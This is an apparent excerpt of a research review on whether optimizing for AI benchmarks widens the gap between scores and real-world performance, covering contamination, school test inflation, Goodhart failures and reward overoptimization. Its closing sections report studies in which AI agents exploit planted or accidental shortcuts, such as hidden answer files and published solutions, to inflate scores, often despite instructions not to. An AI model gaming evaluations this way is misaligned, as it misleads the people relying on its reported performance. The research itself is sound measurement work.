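A model may have learned from material newer than its stated cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the date usually refers to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Developers can add newer material in post-training, the stage that follows. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a small amount of later data. Such leaks make the two groups of problems more alike, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

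A change in the problems themselves would be more worrying. In the Codeforces data, the typical input for a public test case was 18 characters long before the cutoff and 38 after. The link between a problem's difficulty and GPT-4's success also weakened. Memorizing easy problems could explain the weaker link, but so could a change in the problems, and Roberts and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden confounders.

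Simpler before-and-after comparisons are much more vulnerable to this objection. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), all three models scored higher on competition problems from before their cutoffs. The researchers attribute this to contamination, but harder competitions in 2025 would produce the same pattern. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models as forecasters on 208 questions and again on 94 that came after their training data. The two rankings correlated at only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. The paper attributes this to contamination, but 46 of the 94 questions were new additions, and rankings from so few questions are noisy.

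The opposite result isn't conclusive either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that scores on coding tasks can rise after the cutoff. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1's success rate was 1.6 points higher for the earlier periods, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. According to the paper, this interval doesn't limit how much contamination could matter, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

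#### The same papers, two kinds of question

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed that the difference between models' scores on material from before and after their cutoffs can depend on how researchers write the questions. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems from recent mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers published after their cutoffs. But when three of the models filled in missing words in abstracts from the same collection, they scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers.

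The result was similar on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark where models are known to score lower on problems released after their training cutoff. When a language model reworded the problems so that the same solutions still worked, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The paper behind the question ranked as the most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude, correctly, that the absence of a drop doesn't show that a model never saw the material. But exposure doesn't always inflate a score, and having read a paper may not help a model with problems that require working something out. As they suggest, the later papers may also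 have produced easier problems, which could have hidden a drop.

Even a perfect cutoff study would answer only part of the causal question. It estimates how much exposure to certain problems raised the score on them, but exposure can happen by accident when a developer collects text from the web, so a raised score doesn't by itself show that the developer optimized for the benchmark. The study also doesn't measure real-world performance.

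### A worked difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences can help show whether optimizing for the benchmark caused the gap if researchers know when a developer began optimizing and have an external measure from before and after. The invented example below has two developers, only one of which starts training for the benchmark between two releases.

| | Benchmark | External measure | Gap |
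|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing developer, before | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Optimizing developer, after | 78 | 65 | 13 |
| Comparison developer, before | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| Comparison developer, after | 67 | 60 | 7 |

The gap grew by 8 points for the optimizing developer and 3 for the comparison developer, so the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any lasting difference between the developers, and subtracting the comparison developer's change removes anything that affected both, such as the benchmark's questions spreading across the web.

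The estimate is right only if the optimizing developer's gap would also have grown by 3 points without the optimization. If that developer switched to new training data at the same time, and the switch alone would have widened the gap by 8 points, the true effect is zero. If the two developers' gaps moved together over several earlier releases, the assumption is more believable but not proven, because something else may have changed when the optimization began. The comparison developer also has to be unaffected by the optimization. If it trains its model on text written by the optimizing developer's model, its model may pick up some of the same benchmark-specific skill, which would make the estimate too small.

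The calculation combines the noise in eight scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the standard error of the result is 1.5 × √8, or about 4.2 points, so an estimate of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Larger tests would reduce this noise, but averaging out the peculiarities of the two companies requires data from more developers.

Comparing versions of one base model removes the differences that come from pre-training. The physics olympiad paper notes that companies often build several released models on the same pre-trained one. If a company tunes one version for programming contests and another for general use, both share whatever they learned in pre-training, including any test questions. The versions can still differ in whatever else the company chose to put into each. Researchers can remove some of these differences by giving every model the same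 extra training before testing it, but that is an intervention, so the evidence is no longer purely observational.

A dose-response design could compare the gap across developers who tested different numbers of checkpoints on the benchmark. A gap that grows steadily with that number would suggest that optimizing for the benchmark caused it, though computing power would still be a confounder.

### Score inflation in schools

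American schools provide the closest precedent, because states have long attached rewards and penalties to test scores. Researchers compared gains on these high-stakes tests with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students. No student or teacher benefits from a good NAEP result, so schools have little reason to prepare for it.

In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. The testing expert Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". An earlier survey of the state's educators, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), gave this view some support. Respondents credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity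 than to better knowledge or skills. After an expert panel criticized the tests, the state's education commissioner took "strong exception" to the finding that the gains were exaggerated (Education Week, 1995).

#### The "Texas miracle"

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made a more detailed comparison of gains on the state test and NAEP, expressing both in standard deviations. Texas students had to pass the state test to graduate, and its results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP.

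They also compared Texas with the rest of the country. Its NAEP gains were close to the national ones in fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade math, so the reading improvement on NAEP wasn't unusual. But its fourth-grade math scores rose much more than the national average. Something in Texas may have improved math teaching, even though the state test exaggerated the gain.

The gap between Black and white students' scores shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half as large as the one on NAEP.

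In a separate study of 20 Texas schools, average scores on three other tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88, and with the state test at −0.07 to 0.21. This suggests that the state test ranked those schools badly, but 20 schools from one part of Texas can't represent the state.

#### What remained disputed

The comparisons showed that most of the reading gains on the state tests did not carry over to a broad outside test, but they didn't show why. Klein and colleagues say they don't know the sources of the difference, though they consider narrow test preparation plausible.

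One objection is that the state tests and NAEP cover different material. A school that teaches the state curriculum well should improve more on the state test, with or without rewards. A 2008 Education Week article describes this argument and Koretz's reply that teachers learn which topics appear regularly and concentrate on them, which leaves students unprepared for a slightly different test. Koretz also disputes the common belief that aligning tests, standards and teaching protects against score inflation. The two sides partly disagree about what students should gain. If parents want children who can read, skills that don't carry over to a different reading test have little value.

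A stronger design would have included states that used similar tests without the rewards. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a polemical article, argues that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin and relies heavily on one quasi-experiment in an unnamed school district. The article attributes inflated scores to cheating by educators, which would be a different mechanism from teaching to the test.

An outside test such as NAEP can avoid the pressure to raise scores and still give a misleading result if the sample changes. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the share of students excluded from the test went from 4% to 10%. A Hoover Institution publication calls the exclusions the best explanation for the rise. However, Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded students with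 similar students who had taken the state test and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes a similar dispute over Texas, where one RAND team praised the state's NAEP gains just before another found most of them ordinary.

#### Newer evidence from all the states

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the newest comparison, covers two-year trends from 2009 to 2024. Gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The difference in Texas fourth-grade reading had been roughly 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations every two years.

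The state tests overstated progress but still ranked the states' trends fairly well. After correcting for noise, the correlation between state and NAEP trends was between 0.74 and 0.83. Without the correction it would have been about 0.4, because two-year trends on both tests are unreliable. The study lists teaching to the test, cheating, and real differences in what the tests cover as possible causes of the difference, but doesn't attribute it to any one of them.

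### Four ways a measure can fail

Evidence about why a gap exists would help show whether optimization caused it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided failures under Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarize. The table applies these types to benchmarks.

| Type | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
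|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scorers also selects for whatever else raises the score | The winner's lead shrinks on the external measure by about as much as the known imperfect correlation predicts |
| Extremal | The score tracks the target in the usual range but not at extreme scores | The relation between score and external measure bends or breaks among the most optimized models |
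| Causal | The score and target share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other | Changing a feature, such as answer length, raises the score but not the external measure |
| Adversarial | Someone games the measure | The advantage disappears when the developer or model can't exploit the test |

The earlier example of choosing the best of 20 variants was a regressional failure. *Embedded Agency* compares this type to picking basketball players by height alone and describes it as the easiest to correct, since anyone who knows how weak the correlation is can discount the score accordingly. Extremal failures are harder to predict because they occur where nobody has data yet.

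How far the highest scores diverge from the goal depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a score that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the divergence stays mild. If extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and also more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores mostly reflect huge errors, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal. This applies most naturally to scores without an upper limit, like those on Chatbot Arena, because a benchmark that reports a percentage can't have errors of unlimited size.

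Observational data often can't distinguish the types of Goodhart failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Length then predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. According to the paper, this causal failure should look much like a regressional one in its data. Telling them apart requires changing the length and measuring whether quality changes.

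Calling a failure adversarial requires evidence of manipulation, because a model that behaves differently during a test may have misunderstood the prompt. Ulurmak and Kurban would reject the label if the difference disappeared once researchers controlled for such misunderstandings, ordinary differences between the test and real use, and evaluator mistakes.

### Does a causal claim need an experiment?

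Ulurmak and Kurban's rule limits causal language to interventions and mechanistic accounts, so none of the observational results above would qualify. There is a good case for being this strict. Developers choose what to optimize for, when to start and what to publish, and outsiders rarely know enough about those choices to adjust for them. A false causal claim can also lead to the wrong remedy, such as replacing a benchmark when the problem was selective reporting.

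Roberts and colleagues take the other view, borrowed from economics, that an outside event can sometimes serve as an experiment. An experiment is convincing because the treatment doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome, and this is sometimes true of outside events too. OpenAI presumably chose September 2021 as GPT-4's training cutoff for reasons unrelated to any change in Codeforces problems. On this view, exposure probably raised GPT-4's scores on older problems, though the result for titles gives some reason for doubt.

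Researchers could strengthen the case by comparing models with different training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues list cutoffs of October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1 and July 2024 for its successor, R1-0528. Problems published between those dates aren't in the older model's training data but may be in the newer one's. If the newer model's lead is unusually large on exactly those problems, their difficulty can't easily explain it, because both models are tested on the same ones. Few other explanations would remain if several pairs of models showed the same pattern, each with an unusually large lead on problems published between that pair's cutoffs.

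An outside event that changes the pressure to optimize for a benchmark is harder to find. A popular leaderboard might drop a benchmark for an unrelated reason, such as a licensing dispute, so that developers stop working on it. Researchers would also need an external measure from before and after the event. The cutoff studies lack one, and in the school comparisons officials deliberately chose which tests would carry rewards and penalties. So even for someone who accepts natural experiments as evidence of cause, neither group of studies has yet shown that optimizing for a benchmark widened the gap between scores and real-world performance.

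## What can controlled interventions establish?

Researchers who train models themselves can create the missing comparison instead of waiting for a natural experiment. But most experiments that do this measure only part of what the causal claim requires, and many use small models.

### Designing the experiment

To test whether optimizing for a benchmark widens the gap between the score and real-world performance, researchers would:

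1. Take one base model and make several copies.
2. Train some copies towards the benchmark and the others on something else, with the same amount of data and computing power.
3. Test every copy with the same prompts, scaffold and grader, on both the benchmark and an external measure.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and other chance details.
5. Write down before the training starts what result they expect and what would count against it.

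Measuring the benchmark score alone isn't enough, because the same rise in score can mean two very different things.

| | External measure rises | External measure doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Score rises** | The model got better, and the gap depends on which rose more | The training inflated the score |
| **Score doesn't rise** | The benchmark missed a real improvement | The training helped with neither |

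A researcher who has only the score can tell which row an experiment belongs in, but not which column.

Step 4 matters because two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different models. Suppose the gap between score and external measure has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. With one run per condition, the difference between the two conditions has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. With 16 runs per condition, it is about 1.1 points. Adding test questions doesn't reduce the error due to seeds.

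Stating the expected result beforehand keeps researchers from choosing a flattering comparison afterwards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of reward functions found by computer search, required each comparison to pass a statistical test and show a difference of at least 0.05. One comparison showed a difference of 0.055 but failed the test, so the paper reports a miss, although without the rule the result could easily have been taken for a modest success.

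### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can also use training to remove a difference between existing models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced this method in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* to account for developers preparing a model for the kind of question in a benchmark, without necessarily showing it the questions themselves. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the pre-training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores.

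They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in pre-training, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

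They then trained every model on the same practice material and fitted the equation again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. They also ran a controlled experiment on only the older models. They trained one set of copies on this material, compared them with the originals, and then gave both groups the same further training.

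| Lead, in percentage points | Before equal practice | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Trained over untrained older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Trained over untrained older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The controlled experiment shows that practice can create a lead as large as the one the newer models had. Most developers don't publish their training data, so it is still an inference that practice created that lead. The inference is reasonable because older models gained much more from the practice than newer ones did, which suggests that the newer ones had already practiced.

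The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions. The benchmark normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead checked which answer's text the model assigned the highest probability, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. They also converted two benchmarks that evaluators usually score by the answer's text into multiple choice. The newer models had no clear lead on either before the change, but led by 11 and 12 points after it. If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, this skill belongs to S, the part of the score specific to the benchmark.

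Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran no such check for GSM8K, so the conclusion there is less clear. Training on 600,000 math problems may well teach a model some mathematics. If newer models lead because they were trained on more such problems, they may really be better at math, and giving every model the same training would hide an advantage that benefits users. The researchers compare this kind of training to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and don't treat it as cheating.

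#### Do rankings agree after practice?

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training questions before testing it, then compared how different benchmarks ranked the models. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked 12% of model pairs in opposite orders on average after fine-tuning, down from 24%.

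Agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that any of them tracks real-world performance, but one of the comparisons used a measure other than a benchmark. The researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers, all of it newer than the models. Agreement between these rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74. Memorized test questions can't explain that increase, though predicting text is very different from doing a job.

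The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Rankings across such a wide range are weak evidence of whether two benchmarks would put two leading models in the same order. Zhang and colleagues also stress that they measure a model's potential after adaptation, so someone who plans to use a model without adapting it should still test it in that form.

#### Practice without a training set

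The choice of fine-tuning data can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

One proposed method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model first learns the task's format from one labeled example. It then practices on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

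In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the base model, this practice, the lead almost disappeared. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers. It kept its advantage, apparently because that training had added something the practice couldn't.

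The 27-point figure comes from the papers that introduced the models, so some of it may reflect different test settings. MATH-500, one of the benchmarks in the study, is also a problem because the base model can recite a good part of it. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training models on half the questions and testing them on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. But a model that had seen both halves in pre-training would also pass this check.

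Lack of practice can also make a score too low. On a benchmark of clinical decisions, base models did poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after practice.

### Adding test questions to the training data

Detecting contamination shows at most that a model saw the test. Researchers can measure how exposure affects the score by adding a known amount of test data to a model's training data.

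In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to ten copies scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores fell back to the baseline of roughly zero at every dose and model size they report. The models had memorized solutions and learned no usable mathematics from them. If the target is the ability to solve this kind of problem, the result belongs in the top right cell of the table.

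However, models this small can hardly solve MATH problems, so they had little ability that the extra examples could improve. A stronger model might learn something general from the same material. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, which matters little for a jump from near zero to near the maximum but makes smaller differences hard to trust.

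#### How large is a dose of 100 copies?

The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies contain about 140 million. That equals about 21% of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest's. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, it would be 0.0014%.

As a share of the training data, these doses are far higher than is realistic for a commercial model, but the number of repetitions may be realistic, since a popular benchmark can easily have 100 copies on the web. Schaeffer and colleagues found signs that both measures matter. Larger models benefited more from a given number of copies, but further training on fresh text diluted the benefit, and more readily in larger models. It is therefore hard to say whether the effect in a commercial model would be larger or smaller than in these experiments.

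*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that the effect grows with repetition and fades with further training. But for answers repeated 144 times, it was still detectable after the model had trained on a great deal of other text. The experiment inserted different groups of questions at different doses into a single training run. This takes much less compute than training a new model for every dose, but the groups may differ in difficulty, which the paper gives as a possible explanation for one of its results.

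The same treatment can also inflate some benchmarks much more than others. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive fine-tuning on test data raised one model's accuracy by 22.0 points on GSM8K, 32.6 on TruthfulQA and 6.5 on MMLU. Subtracting the same number of points from every contaminated score would therefore not correct them all.

#### Questions that ability can't answer

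*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoided the need for a separate external measure by using tasks that ability could not help solve. Each task came with a code and four possible values to insert into a small program. Only one value made the program work, and nothing in the task revealed which. A model that had never seen the answer could only guess, and would be right about 25% of the time.

Singh split 2,048 of these tasks into two halves. For each model, Singh trained one adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the answers to one half and a second adapter on the answers to the other. Every task therefore had one result with exposure to its answer and one without, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't bias the comparison.

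| Model and type of program | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 |

All four effects were clearly above zero. Their sizes depend on Singh's choices, including 64 repetitions of each answer and adapters that ran at well under full strength, so the effects aren't estimates of how much contamination inflates scores on real benchmarks. Singh also trained each adapter with only one seed, so the reported margins of error cover variation between tasks but not between training runs.

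Exposure still raised scores by 3 to 10 points when Singh reworded the tasks, whereas rewording eliminated the gains in the MATH experiment. This is probably because Singh's models learned a link between a code and a value, both of which stayed in the reworded tasks. The small models in the MATH experiment had memorized strings of text. So a model can do equally well on reworded questions even when part of its score comes from having seen the answers.

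### Random rewards and higher mathematics scores

In 2025, researchers reported that a model could improve at mathematics even when its training rewards didn't depend on whether its answers were correct. Normally, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The researchers instead gave rewards at random.

The best-known result, reported in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, is that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards work here like a placebo in a drug trial. If training with no information about the answers accounts for 21.4 points, the correct rewards added only 7.7. A researcher who tested a new reward on this model without the placebo might credit the reward with the whole gain.

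The gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model came out. This is consistent with inflated scores, but AIME 2025 has only 30 questions and is harder, so it isn't a well-matched test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

#### Looking for memorized problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gain and suspected that the model had memorized the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer benchmark.

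Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data and trained the model on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

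However, the experiment changed the task as well as the contamination. Long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems, and random rewards might help with one and not the other for reasons unrelated to memory. A better comparison would have used new competition problems matched in difficulty to the old ones.

Wu and colleagues also found a more mundane explanation for part of the gain. The base model scored far lower when they put the questions in the official chat format. Much of its apparent improvement during training only brought it up to the score it could already get without that format.

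#### Gains on newly generated problems

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards can also help on newly generated math problems. The study used versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Early versions hardly improved even with correct rewards, and versions from late in pre-training improved with correct rewards but much less with random ones. With versions saved after the developers began training on more carefully chosen data, some runs with random rewards produced large improvements.

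In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. They think training can help a model use abilities it already has, even if the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

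Reporting only the best runs makes the effect look much larger than it usually is. In another experiment, a model was trained 16 times on one set of stored answers with random rewards. It started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in the best run, but the average gain was 4.5 points. The best run accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Someone who ran the experiment only once would probably have found no effect.

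Researchers also disagree about how random rewards affect a model. One explanation involves clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change the probability of an answer. Clipping may favor answers the model is already likely to give, and so strengthen its existing tendencies. Critics calculate that this bias is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and points out that studies in this debate used different setups. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

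There is good evidence that scores can rise after reinforcement learning for reasons other than the rewards being correct. It is much less clear how much of the gain was inflation. Recalling a memorized answer adds to S, but learning to use an existing ability can add to T, the part shared with the target, because users may benefit from it too.

### Tracking a learned reward and a "gold" reward

The experiments that come closest to the full design concern reward models, which learn from human judgments to score answers. Developers use them to train chatbots to give high-scoring answers. In these experiments, the reward model's score serves as the benchmark, and people's actual preferences are the target.

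*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment that used one reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges, so people didn't have to rate every answer. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's ratings. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's score and recorded both the proxy's and the gold model's scores for its answers.

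The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy's score was still going up. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before the optimization. The constants α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, it develops like this:

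| d | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 |

A developer who stopped at 2.7 would have a better model than at the start, but continuing to 7.4 would erase the entire gain, and the proxy's score would not show the loss.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which raising the proxy's score lowers the true reward. Divergence can begin well before that stage, when both are still rising but the proxy's score is rising faster.

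The 2022 experiment also shows why a remedy needs testing on both measures. The researchers penalized the model for moving away from its original answers. At a given distance from those answers, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it would have looked like an improvement if they had measured only the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, and the same formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers can't have been the only cause.

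These experiments are good evidence that optimizing an imperfect measure can widen the gap between the measure and its target, and can eventually harm the target. But the gold measure was a model, so the experiments can't detect any error that the proxies learned from it. It is also unclear how far the curve applies to benchmarks, because developers use most benchmarks differently from reward models. A reward model scores huge numbers of answers during training and directly shapes what the model learns, whereas a developer may look at a benchmark score only every few days.

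### From effect to mechanism

An intervention can show that a change in training widened the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance without showing how it did so. For AI agents, researchers can sometimes follow the process step by step from the record of the files an agent opened and the commands it ran.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, set out in July what such a record has to show:

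1. The test made a shortcut available, such as a published solution or a file with hidden answers.
2. The agent used it.
3. The agent's score was higher as a result.

In one example, the task was to find an efficient way to sort a list. The best possible solution was already public. The agent submitted that solution and the grader gave it full marks, although the agent's record contained no sign of an independent search.

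A file of answers inflates an agent's score only if the agent opens the file, uses the answers in its solution, and the grader gives it credit for them. A faulty grader can also give full marks for an empty file, in which case the score is wrong even though the agent did nothing to exploit the grader.

They measure the size of the effect with

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Researchers can get the second score by removing the shortcut and running the agent again. This rerun is what makes the formula causal, because an agent that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. If it scores 1.0 with the shortcut and 0.8 without, G is only 0.2. When nobody can rerun the task and there is no other sound comparison, Shao and colleagues say that an audit can identify the shortcut but can't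 calculate G.

In an audit of 2,385 records from 15 agent benchmarks, conducted with the help of a language model as judge, 67.0% of the records from one science benchmark showed evidence of shortcuts. Where a paired comparison was possible, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These values of G describe individual cases in which an agent used a shortcut, so they don't mean that whole benchmarks are inflated by 45 to 100 points. If agents exploited a shortcut on a tenth of a benchmark's tasks and G averaged 0.5 on those, the total score would be 5 points too high.

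#### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Researchers can be more certain about the mechanism if they build the shortcut into the task themselves. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026) did this with three artificial data analysis tasks. Each contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but was useless on a hidden one. The agents could ignore the shortcut and do the task honestly.

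Across seven agents, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. Telling the agents not to do this lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The difference between public and hidden scores was large in the flagged runs and close to zero in the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, which partly explains this agreement.

For the causal claim, the hidden test serves as an external measure because it shows how well the agent's solution works on new data. The experiment is good evidence that agents will often take a shortcut if there is one. It can't show how often ordinary benchmarks contain shortcuts, because the researchers made sure every task had one.

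### Applying the results to a commercial model

Ulurmak and Kurban note that a study may offer strong evidence that an intervention had an effect but weak evidence that the effect generalizes to other models. The contamination experiments used models with 34 million to 31 billion parameters, and the random-reward results differed sharply even between model families of similar size.

Few of these experiments had a fully external measure. They compared benchmark scores with scores on reworded questions, other benchmarks or hidden test data, or with scores from a second reward model. None tested whether training a model towards a coding benchmark changed how willing maintainers were to merge its patches.

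An experiment can show that something inflates scores without showing that it inflated a particular product's score. Suppose that a commercial model scores 10 points higher on a benchmark than on a comparable external measure, and that experiments have produced 10-point inflation by adding test questions to the training data. The match does little to show that contamination caused the gap, because prompt format, selection or easier questions could produce the same gap. Attributing it to contamination requires knowing that the questions were in this model's training data, roughly how often they appeared, and how much that level of exposure inflates scores for a model of this size.

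Outsiders can estimate how easy a leaderboard would be to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. For a typical model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the number is 13 if the leaderboard ranks models by average score and 22 if it ranks them by how often they beat other models. The calculation assumes that training on a task is enough to come first on it. It can help a benchmark's designers choose a ranking rule that is harder to manipulate, but it isn't evidence that any developer has manipulated a leaderboard.

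A model's developer could measure the effect of exposure by writing new questions in the style of a benchmark, putting a randomly chosen half of them into the training data, and comparing the finished model's scores on the two halves. This would show the effect of a known amount of exposure on a model of that size. To find out how many points contamination added to the model's published score, the developer would also have to search the training data for the benchmark's own questions.

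## What evidence would show that a benchmark still tracks its target?

Studies that look for a gap between a benchmark and real-world performance can find none. Anyone who claims that a benchmark has diverged should therefore say in advance which results would change their mind. Otherwise they can explain away any result, by attributing a rising score to developers gaming the test, a flat score to saturation, and good performance on outside tasks to those tasks having leaked too.

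### Results that would count against divergence

| Result | What it would count against | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models gain as much on new items that developers couldn't see | Familiarity with the old items inflated the score | Old and new items may reward the same shortcuts |
| The gains hold under prompts that developers didn't choose | Developers tuned the model to one format | All the prompts may be tidier than real ones |
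| Models improve as much on external tasks, measured on a comparable scale | The score is rising faster than the target | The external tasks may share the benchmark's faults |
| The benchmark predicts external results within each group of models | The benchmark only separates strong models from weak ones | Models that nobody tested may behave differently |

Results from outside the benchmark are the most direct evidence, since private test items and new prompts can only rule out particular explanations for a gap between scores and real-world performance. It also matters whether the benchmark tracks real-world performance within groups, such as the leading models or one company's models, because a strong correlation across models of all sizes is little help in choosing between the best three.

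Some of this evidence already exists for some benchmarks. Models ranked in almost the same order on the remade ImageNet as on the original, and the leading models in the GSM1k study did about as well on new problems as on old ones.

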